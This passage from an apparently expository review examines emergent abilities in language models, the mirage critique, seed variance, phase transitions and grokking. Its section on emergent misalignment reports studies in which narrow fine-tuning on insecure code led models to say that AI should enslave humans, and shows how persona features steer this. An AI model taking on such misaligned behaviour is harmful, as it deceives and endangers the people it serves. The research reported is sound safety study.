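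Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer may hide gradual improvement. They checked six tasks and found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the scores were still flat. They thought the scoring could not be the whole explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where no long answer has to be perfect.

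Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a formula. Suppose that as models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly, so that the probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

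| Chance that one token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to accuracy, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 42. The average number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one each time. The same answers therefore show a sudden gain in ability when plotted by accuracy, but steady progress when plotted by wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves from the formula look much like the published ones.

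Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.2, a model gets all five tokens right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model they could query scored above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under only four of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. One was exact string match, which requires a perfect answer. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and nothing otherwise. A model's score on a question could therefore go from zero to full marks when its probability for the correct option rises only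 from 24 to 26 percent, which also counters Wei and colleagues' point about multiple choice.

The 92 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Rescoring the same outputs gave more convincing evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer, the jumps disappeared and the improvement became smooth. They also created jumps on purpose in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks improved gradually, but seemed to gain the ability all at once when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

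So the scoring produced some of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that it produced all of them, and they stated that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most of these curves use a single training run for each model size. Training involves chance, because a *random seed* determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only the seed changes.

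Researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the networks grew, more runs ended up in the high cluster. The most common result therefore jumped at a certain size, even though the average and the share of successful runs rose gradually. The one real threshold was at three layers, below which networks never learned the method, but it came well before the size at which most runs succeeded.

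This can mislead. Suppose that 30 percent of runs succeed at one model size and 70 percent at the next, and that a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one zero. The average rises from 27 to 63 percent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing a failure followed by a success, and would report that the ability jumped from zero to 90 percent. The chance of seeing the reverse is 9 percent.

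If the clusters came only from harsh scoring, they should disappear under a continuous metric. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the clusters remained. They found the same thing in two other experiments:

- They took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10 percent of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split between nearly zero and at least 25 percent, which is the score for guessing. The loss was also split, and a statistical test made a single cluster very unlikely (p < 0.001). The larger model's runs were all at about 25 percent or better.
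- They trained small networks from scratch on English sentences that fit two rules for forming questions, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the grammatical rule on every new sentence, and some followed the other rule every time. With three layers, the runs formed one group at around 70 percent.

The first experiment is the closest to a real language model, but it tests less than it seems to, because the models were relearning an exam after losing two layers, and those in the lower cluster failed mainly because they did not answer in the required format. Nobody has trained hundreds of frontier models from scratch to see whether they split this way, and the cost makes it unlikely anyone will. Baherwani and colleagues did find a similar pattern in ordinary pre-training. Some of their smaller models never learned the repetition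 task, but all ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

Both sides were therefore partly right. A particular model may really have a skill that a nearly identical one lacks, and no choice of metric removes the difference. But the size at which a skill first appears in a published curve may depend a good deal on chance.

### Forecasting a jump

Better metrics have not made abilities easy to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from later work that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. They prefer to predict a model's perplexity, and they assume that models trained on the same data to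 the same perplexity have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues give some reason to doubt this assumption for skills near their threshold, because the training losses of their 80 Qwen runs formed a single smooth hump while the losses on MMLU did not.

A newer method gets information out of models that score zero by helping them. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution to each problem and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help. More help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their law is

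accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The βs are numbers that the researchers estimate from small models with different amounts of help. To predict a large model's score on the original test, they enter its C and set H to zero. The full version has three more parameters, for a floor and for upper and lower limits other than 0 and 1.

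They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a series of models trained for such experiments. In this test, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped by influencing the choice of each token. Using only models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's training computation, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests in their main comparison, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

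The small models in these experiments could do the tasks barely or not at all, so an ability can be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense and still be predictable. However, the method needs correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems. The large models also already existed, so the experiments tested the method on known results rather than making advance predictions. Chance affected the accuracy too, since the average error in the GSM8K experiment was 3.3 points with up to three seeds per size but 10.2 with only one.

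Researchers may also be able to predict an ability during training, before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small networks that differed only in their seed, and watched for an attention head that picks out the previous token. This head formed about 975 training steps before the network could copy repeated sequences, and its timing predicted the later ability almost perfectly. But when Howe changed the artificial language so that the head was useful for something else, it also formed in all ten networks that could not learn copying. Such monitoring works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already understand.

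### Emergent misalignment

The term *emergent misalignment* refers to bad behavior that appears outside the narrow task a model was trained on, and has nothing to do with size. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained it a little further, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their figures. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect went away when the training examples presented the same code as material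 for a security course.

"Emergent" here originally meant that nobody had trained for the behaviour or expected it. Researchers have since looked inside the models, so one can also ask whether the behaviour is emergent in the stricter sense, which would require that a few internal variables predict it without the need for other details.

Two papers identify good candidates. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found several features associated with bad characters. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment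 with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 percent of cases, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal, which is much better evidence that the features cause misalignment than a correlation would be.

Nadaf instead looked for the relevant structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, with instructions that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. In each of four subject areas, four directions out of 5,120 captured the main differences, and these directions overlapped strongly across subject areas. Blocking the shared directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced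 misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

The blocked model may have scored zero because it learned nothing from its training, since it also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the contrast that made the original discovery striking. It was misaligned in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. Nadaf did see the expected difference in a more sensitive internal measurement.

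The evidence for an effective theory is therefore good but incomplete. A handful of variables largely predict how often a model misbehaves. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models trained on different kinds of harmful data changed in nearly the same internal direction. This suggests that the details of the data matter little once we know how far a model has moved. But the variables would also have to account for the rest of the change in behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that misaligned models, besides switching to a worse character, become less able to keep up any character consistently, so their answers to the same question vary more. If this is right, knowing how strongly the "toxic persona" feature is active is not enough to account for their behaviour. Researchers also still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment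 Is Alike* (2026) lists explanations based on personas, on the intention that the data implies, and on the training process itself.

If Nadaf is right that the structure was there before fine-tuning, then it was the model's compact representation of characters that emerged in the stricter sense, during earlier training, and the fine-tuning only used it. A developer who wants to prevent the problem would then have reason to examine what a model has learned about characters before fine-tuning it, as well as to filter the fine-tuning data.

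### When "emergence" and "mirage" mislead

Calling an ability "emergent" can pass for explaining it. The word also tends to suggest that nobody could have predicted the ability and that the model has reorganized itself internally. These are separate claims, and a jump in a score doesn't establish either of them.

The word "mirage" is misleading in the other direction. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the *suddenness* of some abilities was an illusion. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers, but someone who remembers only the paper's title may think that it couldn't, or that larger models bring nothing new.

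A metric that produces a jump can still be the right one to use. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the right account, so someone who wants a model to make transfers should care about pᴸ, the probability that every digit is right, and not the average number of correct digits. The same applies to harmful tasks. If breaking into a computer network takes 20 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.8, it gets in about 1 percent of the time, assuming it cannot retry a step. At 0.95, it gets in about 36 percent of the time. The network's owner then faces a much greater danger, even though the model may have improved smoothly at each step. Recording how many steps each attempt completes gives testers a chance to see this coming, which they may not do if they count only successful break-ins.

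## Phase transitions in physics and in machine learning

Wei and colleagues called the sudden appearance of an ability a phase transition, borrowing a term that has strict criteria in physics. Physicists have also studied which transitions come with warning signs. Both points bear on whether a dangerous ability could appear in a new model without warning.

### What makes a change a phase transition

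To claim a phase transition, physicists name two quantities. The *control parameter* is the one they vary, such as temperature. The *order parameter* takes different values in different phases, as density does in a liquid and its vapour. They then claim that the order parameter is *singular* at some value of the control parameter, meaning that it jumps or its graph has a sharp corner.

Strictly, this can happen only in an infinitely large system, because the average properties of finitely many particles vary smoothly with temperature. A simple case shows where the jump comes from. Suppose that N particles can settle together into state A or state B, and that B has an advantage of δ per particle, in suitable units. The probability of finding them in B is

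1 / (1 + e^(−Nδ))

With 10 particles, moving δ from −0.01 to +0.01 raises this probability from 47.5 to 52.5 percent. With 1,000 particles, the same change raises it from 0.005 to 99.995 percent. The curve is smooth for every finite N, but it gets steeper as N grows, and in the infinite limit it becomes a jump at δ = 0. A glass of water has so many molecules that nobody could distinguish its curve from a jump.

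Other changes, called *smooth crossovers*, stop getting steeper once the system is large enough. A steep curve from a system of one size could come from either a phase transition or a crossover, so physicists compare systems of several sizes, a method called *finite-size scaling*.

A phase transition can be defined without mentioning heat. Wolfram Science's *Phase transitions* applies the term to any discontinuous change in a system with many components as a parameter varies, though it notes that some physicists would reserve the term for a narrower class of changes in equilibrium physics. Even the broad definition requires a parameter, many components and a discontinuity.

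In a *first-order* transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at ordinary pressure, for example, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. The two phases can exist side by side, like bubbles in a kettle, and the old phase can persist after the new one becomes more stable. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a disturbance sets off freezing. Physicists call such a state *metastable*. The ice then doesn't melt until 0°C, so the water freezes and melts at different temperatures, which is called *hysteresis*. In a *continuous* transition, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated Ising magnet, the order parameter shrinks to zero without a jump, and its fluctuations become very large near the transition.

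### Transitions without heat or molecules

Mathematicians have proved that phase transitions also occur in systems outside physics. One example is a set of n villages in which each pair is joined by a road with probability c/n, so that a village has c roads on average. Let S be the share of villages in the largest connected group when n is very large.

A village lies outside that group only if all its neighbours do. The number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, so the probability that none of them belongs to the group is e^(−cS). This probability must equal 1 − S, which gives

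S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. When c is 1 or less, it is the only solution, because for any positive S the right-hand side is less than cS, which is no more than S. When c is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the actual size of the group, about 0.18 at c = 1.1 and 0.58 at c = 1.5. The order parameter S therefore stays at zero up to c = 1 and then rises without a jump, though its slope changes abruptly. This makes the transition continuous. In a finite network the slope changes gradually. At c = 1 the largest group has on the order of n^(2/3) villages, or roughly 10 percent of a thousand villages but 1 percent of a million.

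This result has exact conditions and is easy to overinterpret. *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) uses the threshold to describe how separate parts could join into an "integrated whole". But at c = 1.1, more than four-fifths of the nodes are still outside the largest group, and two nodes in the group may be connected only by a very long chain of links.

The perceptron, Rosenblatt's early learning machine, has a phase transition too. It sorts patterns into two classes by adding up its inputs with N adjustable weights. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated the probability that some setting of the weights correctly classifies P random patterns with random labels. It equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 10 weights, the probability is 91 percent for 15 patterns and 15 percent for 25. With 100 weights, it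 is over 99.99 percent for 150 patterns and under 0.1 percent for 250. At exactly two patterns per weight, it is always one half. As the number of weights approaches infinity, the perceptron can store any random set below that ratio and none above it. This limit does not apply to photographs or sentences, which are far from random.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

The best theoretical case for phase transitions in trained networks concerns *grokking*, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained networks on small mathematical tasks such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a 7-hour clock, 5 + 4 = 2). The networks soon memorized all their training examples but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, they quickly learned to answer the new ones too.

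Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition for two kinds of small network. In one, a "student" network learns to imitate a simple "teacher" function. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between the weights of a student neuron and those of the teacher. The control parameter combines several quantities:

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

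Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons, σ² the noise in training and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. Doubling the amount of data therefore quadruples u, and doubling the number of neurons halves it. While u is small, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At a critical value (about 30.2 for one choice of teacher), some neurons move to an overlap near +1 or −1 while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialize. The transition is first-order because the new overlaps appear far from zero instead of growing gradually from it.

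The term keeps its formal content here, but under strong assumptions. The data, the inputs and the number of neurons must all grow towards infinity at set rates. The theory also describes a network that has already reached equilibrium. A metastable memorizing state would naturally explain the long delay in grokking, but an equilibrium theory does not predict how long that state lasts. Rubin and colleagues also use an approximation that, as they acknowledge, removes the difference between training examples and new ones, although they report that the same internal changes occur with finite data, where that difference exists. Their theory therefore explains delayed generalization less well than it explains a sudden change in what neurons represent.

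In a different task, researchers could check a prediction from a theory of random graphs. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on an artificial language. Its rules specify which properties each thing can have, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. These rules form a graph that links things to properties. If someone adds random links between E things and K properties, a giant connected group appears at about √(EK) links, so four times as many properties require twice as many links. The researchers report that their graph model predicts how the point of sudden improvement shifts when they change the structure of the data. They knew that structure because they had designed the language, but nobody has a comparable graph for the text that commercial models learn from.

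### How a result about branching trees became one about language models

Wei and colleagues wrote that the sudden change in ability is "also known as a *phase transition*", which they explained as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. They cited a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg but did not test for a phase transition.

Huberman and Hogg did have a phase transition, but in quite different models, which Luu (2017) explains in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. One is a tree of processes in which each process starts an average of z others. The expected number of processes is 1 + z + z² + …, which equals 1/(1 − z) if z is below 1. It is 10 at z = 0.9 and 100 at z = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at z = 1. If the tree has a limited number of levels, the total stays finite and varies smoothly with z.

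Huberman and Hogg applied this to programs that search through a tree of options. If each point has b branches and the program fails to rule out a wrong branch with probability p, then z = bp. The length of the search grows in proportion to the depth of the tree when z is below 1, and exponentially when z is above 1. With ten branches, a program that misses 9 percent of the wrong ones therefore has linear growth, while one that misses 11 percent has exponential growth. They also studied activity that spreads between linked nodes. According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), they predicted sudden transitions in AI systems whose connectivity passes a critical value.

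To apply the result to GPT-3, one would have to identify what corresponds to z in a language model, and Wei and colleagues did not. Their charts also lack a control parameter separate from size. In the tree, z is the control parameter and the number of levels is the size, so one can hold z fixed, enlarge the tree and see whether the curve sharpens. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against model size or training computation, so their charts cannot show what happens to a threshold as size goes to infinity.

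Nor do physicists define a phase transition as something unforeseeable. They routinely locate transitions in large systems by simulating small ones.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) compares the sudden progress of language models to a phase transition, then adds that this is more than a metaphor because Wei and colleagues made it "concrete and rigorous". A few pages later, McKenzie writes that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities, that discontinuities exist only in infinite systems, and that plotting data from finite systems involves many subtleties. All three points are correct, and together they contradict "rigorous". By McKenzie's count, other papers had cited Wei and colleagues more than 5,500 times within four years.

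Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, proved that certain infinite arrays of model neurons must have phase transitions, but warned that the corresponding finite arrays may have none. The finite arrays may instead show distinct changes in temporary, "metastable" behaviour.

### Abrupt changes during training

Other researchers use the term for changes during a single model's training. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers in 2022 and found that every one with more than one layer went through a "phase change" after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They measured how much the earlier part of a passage improves a model's predictions of the later part. The improvement was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, at every model size. The change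 coincided with the formation of *induction heads*, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences.

This is strong evidence that the models reorganized internally, and it would be just as strong without the word "phase". But the horizontal axis is training time, which is not a control parameter in the physicist's sense. Water in a freezer also changes abruptly at some point, but physicists explain the change by the temperature, and when it happens depends on the freezer. To show a phase transition, Olsson and colleagues would have needed to hold some quantity fixed while the models settled, and to test whether the change sharpens with size.

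*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes a bolder claim with less evidence. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, in five runs. Around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics of its output changed together. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, its stock of wrong words peaked and then fell sharply, and correct words began to appear at more regular intervals.

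Hong and Hong argue that so many independent measures would not change at once unless the transition were real. However, they computed all the measures from the same generated text. A model that starts to write "you" instead of "y" will change the average word length, the number of different words and the spacing of correct words together. Hong and Hong also interpret the temporary rise in wrong words as the crossing of a barrier, as in a first-order transition. A simpler explanation is that a model that begins to attempt longer words has many more ways to be wrong, since there are 26 possible strings of one letter and 17,576 of three. They used one size of model and left finite-size scaling to future work, so they have shown a fairly abrupt change in spelling but not a phase transition.

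Their review of earlier work also shows how easily the formal content gets lost. They reverse the perceptron result, writing that a perceptron trained on random patterns goes from unlearnable to learnable as the number of examples per weight rises. They say Huberman and Hogg's paper studies problems that are hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, whereas Luu describes it as covering branching processes, search and spreading activation.

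### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the comparison that the other studies of trained networks lack. They argue that a steep curve from one system is not evidence of a transition, and they state in advance which results would count against one. Their test has five steps:

1. *Size.* They trained networks on addition modulo a prime number p and used p as the size of the system. Varying the width or depth of the network would have changed the kind of model, whereas varying p enlarges one family of tasks. They first used 13 primes from 53 to 251.
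2. *Control parameter.* This is f, the fraction of all p² possible sums that the network sees in training. They tried ten values, with 50 random seeds for each combination of p and f.
3. *Order parameter.* They measured along which directions the network's internal activity varies, and took the logarithm of the variation in the five strongest directions divided by the variation in all the others. If the five account for half the variation, the result is 0, and if they account for 90 percent, it is ln 9, or about 2.2. As f increased, this number rose, and it rose more steeply for larger primes.
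4. *Crossing curves.* For each p and f, they computed U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over seeds. In a magnet, curves of this ratio for different sizes cross at the transition. The curves for different primes crossed near f = 0.39, and the crossing point did not drift significantly as p grew.
5. *Comparison with a smooth crossover.* At a transition, the peak in the fluctuations of the order parameter should keep growing with size, whereas in a crossover it should level off. Bi and colleagues fitted both a power law, which grows forever, and a curve of the form 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off.

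They compared the two fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a fit by its errors plus a penalty for each adjustable number. Both curves had two adjustable numbers, so their scores differed only because of their errors. The power law scored 11.4 points better. When they repeated the test on six primes up to 397, with values of f packed closely around the transition, it scored 16.8 points better. If each prime supplied one peak, the squared errors of the levelling-off curve were about 16 times as large as the power law's. The crossings also moved closer together, with a spread of 0.019 instead of 0.057. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar but somewhat weaker results in the first test.

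Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Extrapolating the lowest value of U to infinite size gave about 0 in the first test, which suggests a continuous transition, and −0.67 in the second, which suggests a first-order one. But at a first-order transition the 50 seeds should split into two groups, one in each phase, and they formed a single group. Estimates of one of the numbers that describe a continuous transition ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on the sizes compared.

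Their central result, that a growing peak fits better than one that levels off, is also less secure than the 16.8 points suggest. The levelling-off curve they tested, 1 − e^(−bp), rises fastest at the start and then flattens. If the peak in a crossover grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off only beyond p = 397, a power law would still have fit better than that curve over the primes tested. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they ruled out just one simple kind of crossover.

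Bi and colleagues also measured fluctuations differently from physicists. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of the order parameter by the size of the system. Bi and colleagues multiplied it by the number of seeds, which was always 50, so the scaling law for magnets does not directly apply to their peak. They argue correctly that a constant factor does not affect whether the peak grows or levels off, but the factor for a magnet grows with the system's size.

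The crossing test depends on where the order parameter's zero is set. If m follows a bell curve centred on zero, U is 0, but adding two standard deviations to every measurement raises U to 0.43. In a magnet, the symmetry between up and down fixes the zero. Here, the zero is the point at which a chosen number of directions, the top five, account for exactly half the variation. Using three directions gave consistent crossings, while using ten weakened the contrast between the strong directions and the rest.

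Training time may matter most. No run lasted longer than 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With f = 0.4, a run of that length shows each training example about 18,000 times when p = 53, but only about 325 times when p = 397. Grokking happens late by definition, so some networks that Bi and colleagues counted as disordered might have generalized with more training. The network's width also stayed the same throughout, and Bi and colleagues expect its limited capacity to begin to matter for much larger primes.

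Even so, this is the most informative of these experiments, because its claim could have failed at several points and did not. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, also applied finite-size scaling to grokking, but with nearly opposite choices. Wang varied the size of the model, which Bi and colleagues reject as a size variable, and measured how far bursts of change in the training signal extend through the network. Wang concludes that the network drives itself to a critical point, while Bi and colleagues find a transition only when they set f to the right value. The two studies apply the same physics to the same phenomenon but differ on what to enlarge and what to measure, so physics has not settled the matter for language models.

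### Would a dangerous ability arrive without warning?

Wei and colleagues' explanation of "phase transition" suggests an argument about safety:

1. Dangerous abilities appear in AI models by phase transition.
2. Phase transitions give no warning.
3. Therefore, tests on smaller models cannot reassure anyone about larger ones.

The evidence for premise 1 is weak. The best evidence comes from networks that learn modular addition, and nobody has run a comparable test for skills such as breaking into computers.

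Premise 2 is false as a general statement, and the network of villages is a counterexample. Below c = 1, the share of villages in the largest group, S, is practically zero, so a chart of S is flat. But the average size of the group to which a random village belongs is 1/(1 − c), the same formula as for Huberman and Hogg's tree. It is 2 at c = 0.5, about 3.3 at c = 0.7 and 10 at c = 0.9. The reciprocals of these sizes, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, lie on a straight line that reaches zero at c = 1, so someone who plots them can predict exactly where the transition will occur without having seen it.

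Many systems also recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a transition, which is called *critical slowing down*. Suppose a quantity keeps a fraction a of its deviation from normal at each step and receives a small random push. Its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − a²). When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, this factor rises from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50, and the time a disturbance takes to fade by half rises from 1 step to about 7 to about 69. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the cases where researchers have looked for these signs.

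First-order transitions are more worrying. *Entropy Collapse* states that they have no critical slowing down, and argues from this that early warnings based on entropy cannot work for a class of self-reinforcing systems. The first claim is too strong as a general rule. If the old state persists until it loses its stability, the system does slow down first, and many of the ecological examples are sudden collapses of this kind. If a chance disturbance tips the system over earlier, as when supercooled water freezes, there may be little or no warning. So premise 2 holds for some transitions, and anyone who relies on it has to show that the dangerous ability would arrive through one of those.

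Researchers have found some precursors in neural networks, such as the attention head Howe used to forecast copying. Kendiukhov argues that developers should watch training for precursors of unsafe behaviour. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an internal signal in image networks that departed from its normal course about eight epochs before accuracy did. The result comes from one seed per condition, with thresholds chosen afterwards. In one case the early signal preceded an improvement, so a developer could infer from it that something was about to change, but not whether the change would be bad.

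The conclusion in line 3 also confuses two meanings of "smaller", having fewer villages and having a lower c. A small network with c = 1.5 already has a large connected group and behaves roughly like a huge network with the same c, while a network of any size with c = 0.5 has no such group. Testing a small model is reassuring about a large one only if the two are alike in whatever controls the transition, and developers usually change the amount of data, the training methods and the size together. They also tend to scale up in big steps, so if the warning signs occur only just below the threshold, a developer who multiplies the training computation by ten may miss them.

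A narrower conclusion holds without any appeal to physics. If a small model scores zero on a dangerous task, testers can infer little about a larger model unless they also record partial progress or, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, give hints. This limit doesn't apply to tests of the large model itself, which developers can run before they release it.

Metastability and hysteresis suggest two further hypotheses. First, a model that lacks an ability may not have trained long enough. In grokking, for example, anyone who tested the network during the memorizing stage would have concluded that it could not add. Second, an unwanted trait may be harder to remove than to create. Suppose the trait appears when developers raise the share of some kind of data above 10 percent. If the change has hysteresis, lowering the share to 9 percent may not remove the trait. Researchers could check this by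 raising the share in steps and then lowering it, while training the same network throughout.

### Does a smooth curve rule out surprises?

A system can change drastically without a phase transition in the strict sense, so sceptics are mistaken when they infer, as they sometimes do, that AI will hold no surprises because no phase transition has been proven. Every trained network is finite, so strictly speaking none of them has a singularity, but neither does the water in a pipe, which still bursts the pipe when it freezes. In a network of 1,000 villages, raising the average number of roads per village from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the largest connected group from a few percent of the villages to more than half. The change is smooth, but it would matter a great deal if the villages were computers and the roads were routes for a virus.

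Failing to find a transition is weak evidence that none exists if the test could not have detected one. A study of only one model size cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover, so it cannot rule out either.

Surprises can also come from changes that have no fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues describe an early experiment in training models to follow written instructions. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who had tried the method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. But other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which it began to help was not a fixed critical point.

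## Hallucination and the theorems about false statements

*Hallucination* kept almost none of its formal content in AI, whereas *phase transition*, borrowed from physics, kept some. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. The person usually believes it is real, and some psychiatrists use "pseudohallucination" when the person knows it isn't. A language model that invents a court case has not misperceived anything because, as LaCroix and colleagues point out, it has no perceptual system. Researchers have since given the word new definitions and proved theorems about them. Some of these theorems seem to show that false statements are unavoidable.

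### Three routes into computing

In 1982 the word "hallucination" described failed text analysis. That year, Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts* described Scrabble, a program that summarized short texts using many predictions about what texts on a given topic usually contain. Such a program can find an expected event in a text that never mentions it, an error closer to a false perception than most of those the word later described.

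In image processing, "hallucination" was something researchers wanted. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word in 2000 for generating new pixels when enlarging a picture. To turn a face of 32 by 24 pixels into one of 128 by 96, a program must produce 16 pixels for every one it receives, using what it has learned about faces. *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, a forum post, quotes a survey that describes this as something "we take advantage of rather than avoid".

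The word took on its present meaning with networks that write text. Andrej Karpathy used it in a 2015 blog post about such networks. *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice* traces another early use to a linguistics blog, which in 2017 applied the word to Google Translate's output when given meaningless repetitions of foreign characters. The word had been praise for a technique that sharpens photographs by inventing detail, but invented detail is a fault in a translation, so the word came to name an error.

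### Contradicting a source and contradicting the world

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates two kinds of hallucination. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from a text the model was given, and a *factuality* hallucination contradicts the real world. If a newspaper article wrongly says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, a summary that gives the correct year, 1932, contains a faithfulness hallucination, and one that repeats 1923 contains a factuality hallucination. A test of summaries would penalize the first answer and a test of general knowledge would penalize the second, so a low "hallucination rate" on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on the other.

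The meanings of narrower terms vary too. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* calls a statement *extrinsic* if the supplied text neither supports nor refutes it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality. The summary with the correct year would not be extrinsic in either sense, but a true detail that the article omits would be extrinsic in the first sense only. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (2024), which surveyed 171 practitioners and reviewed the literature, found no agreement on what *hallucination* means.

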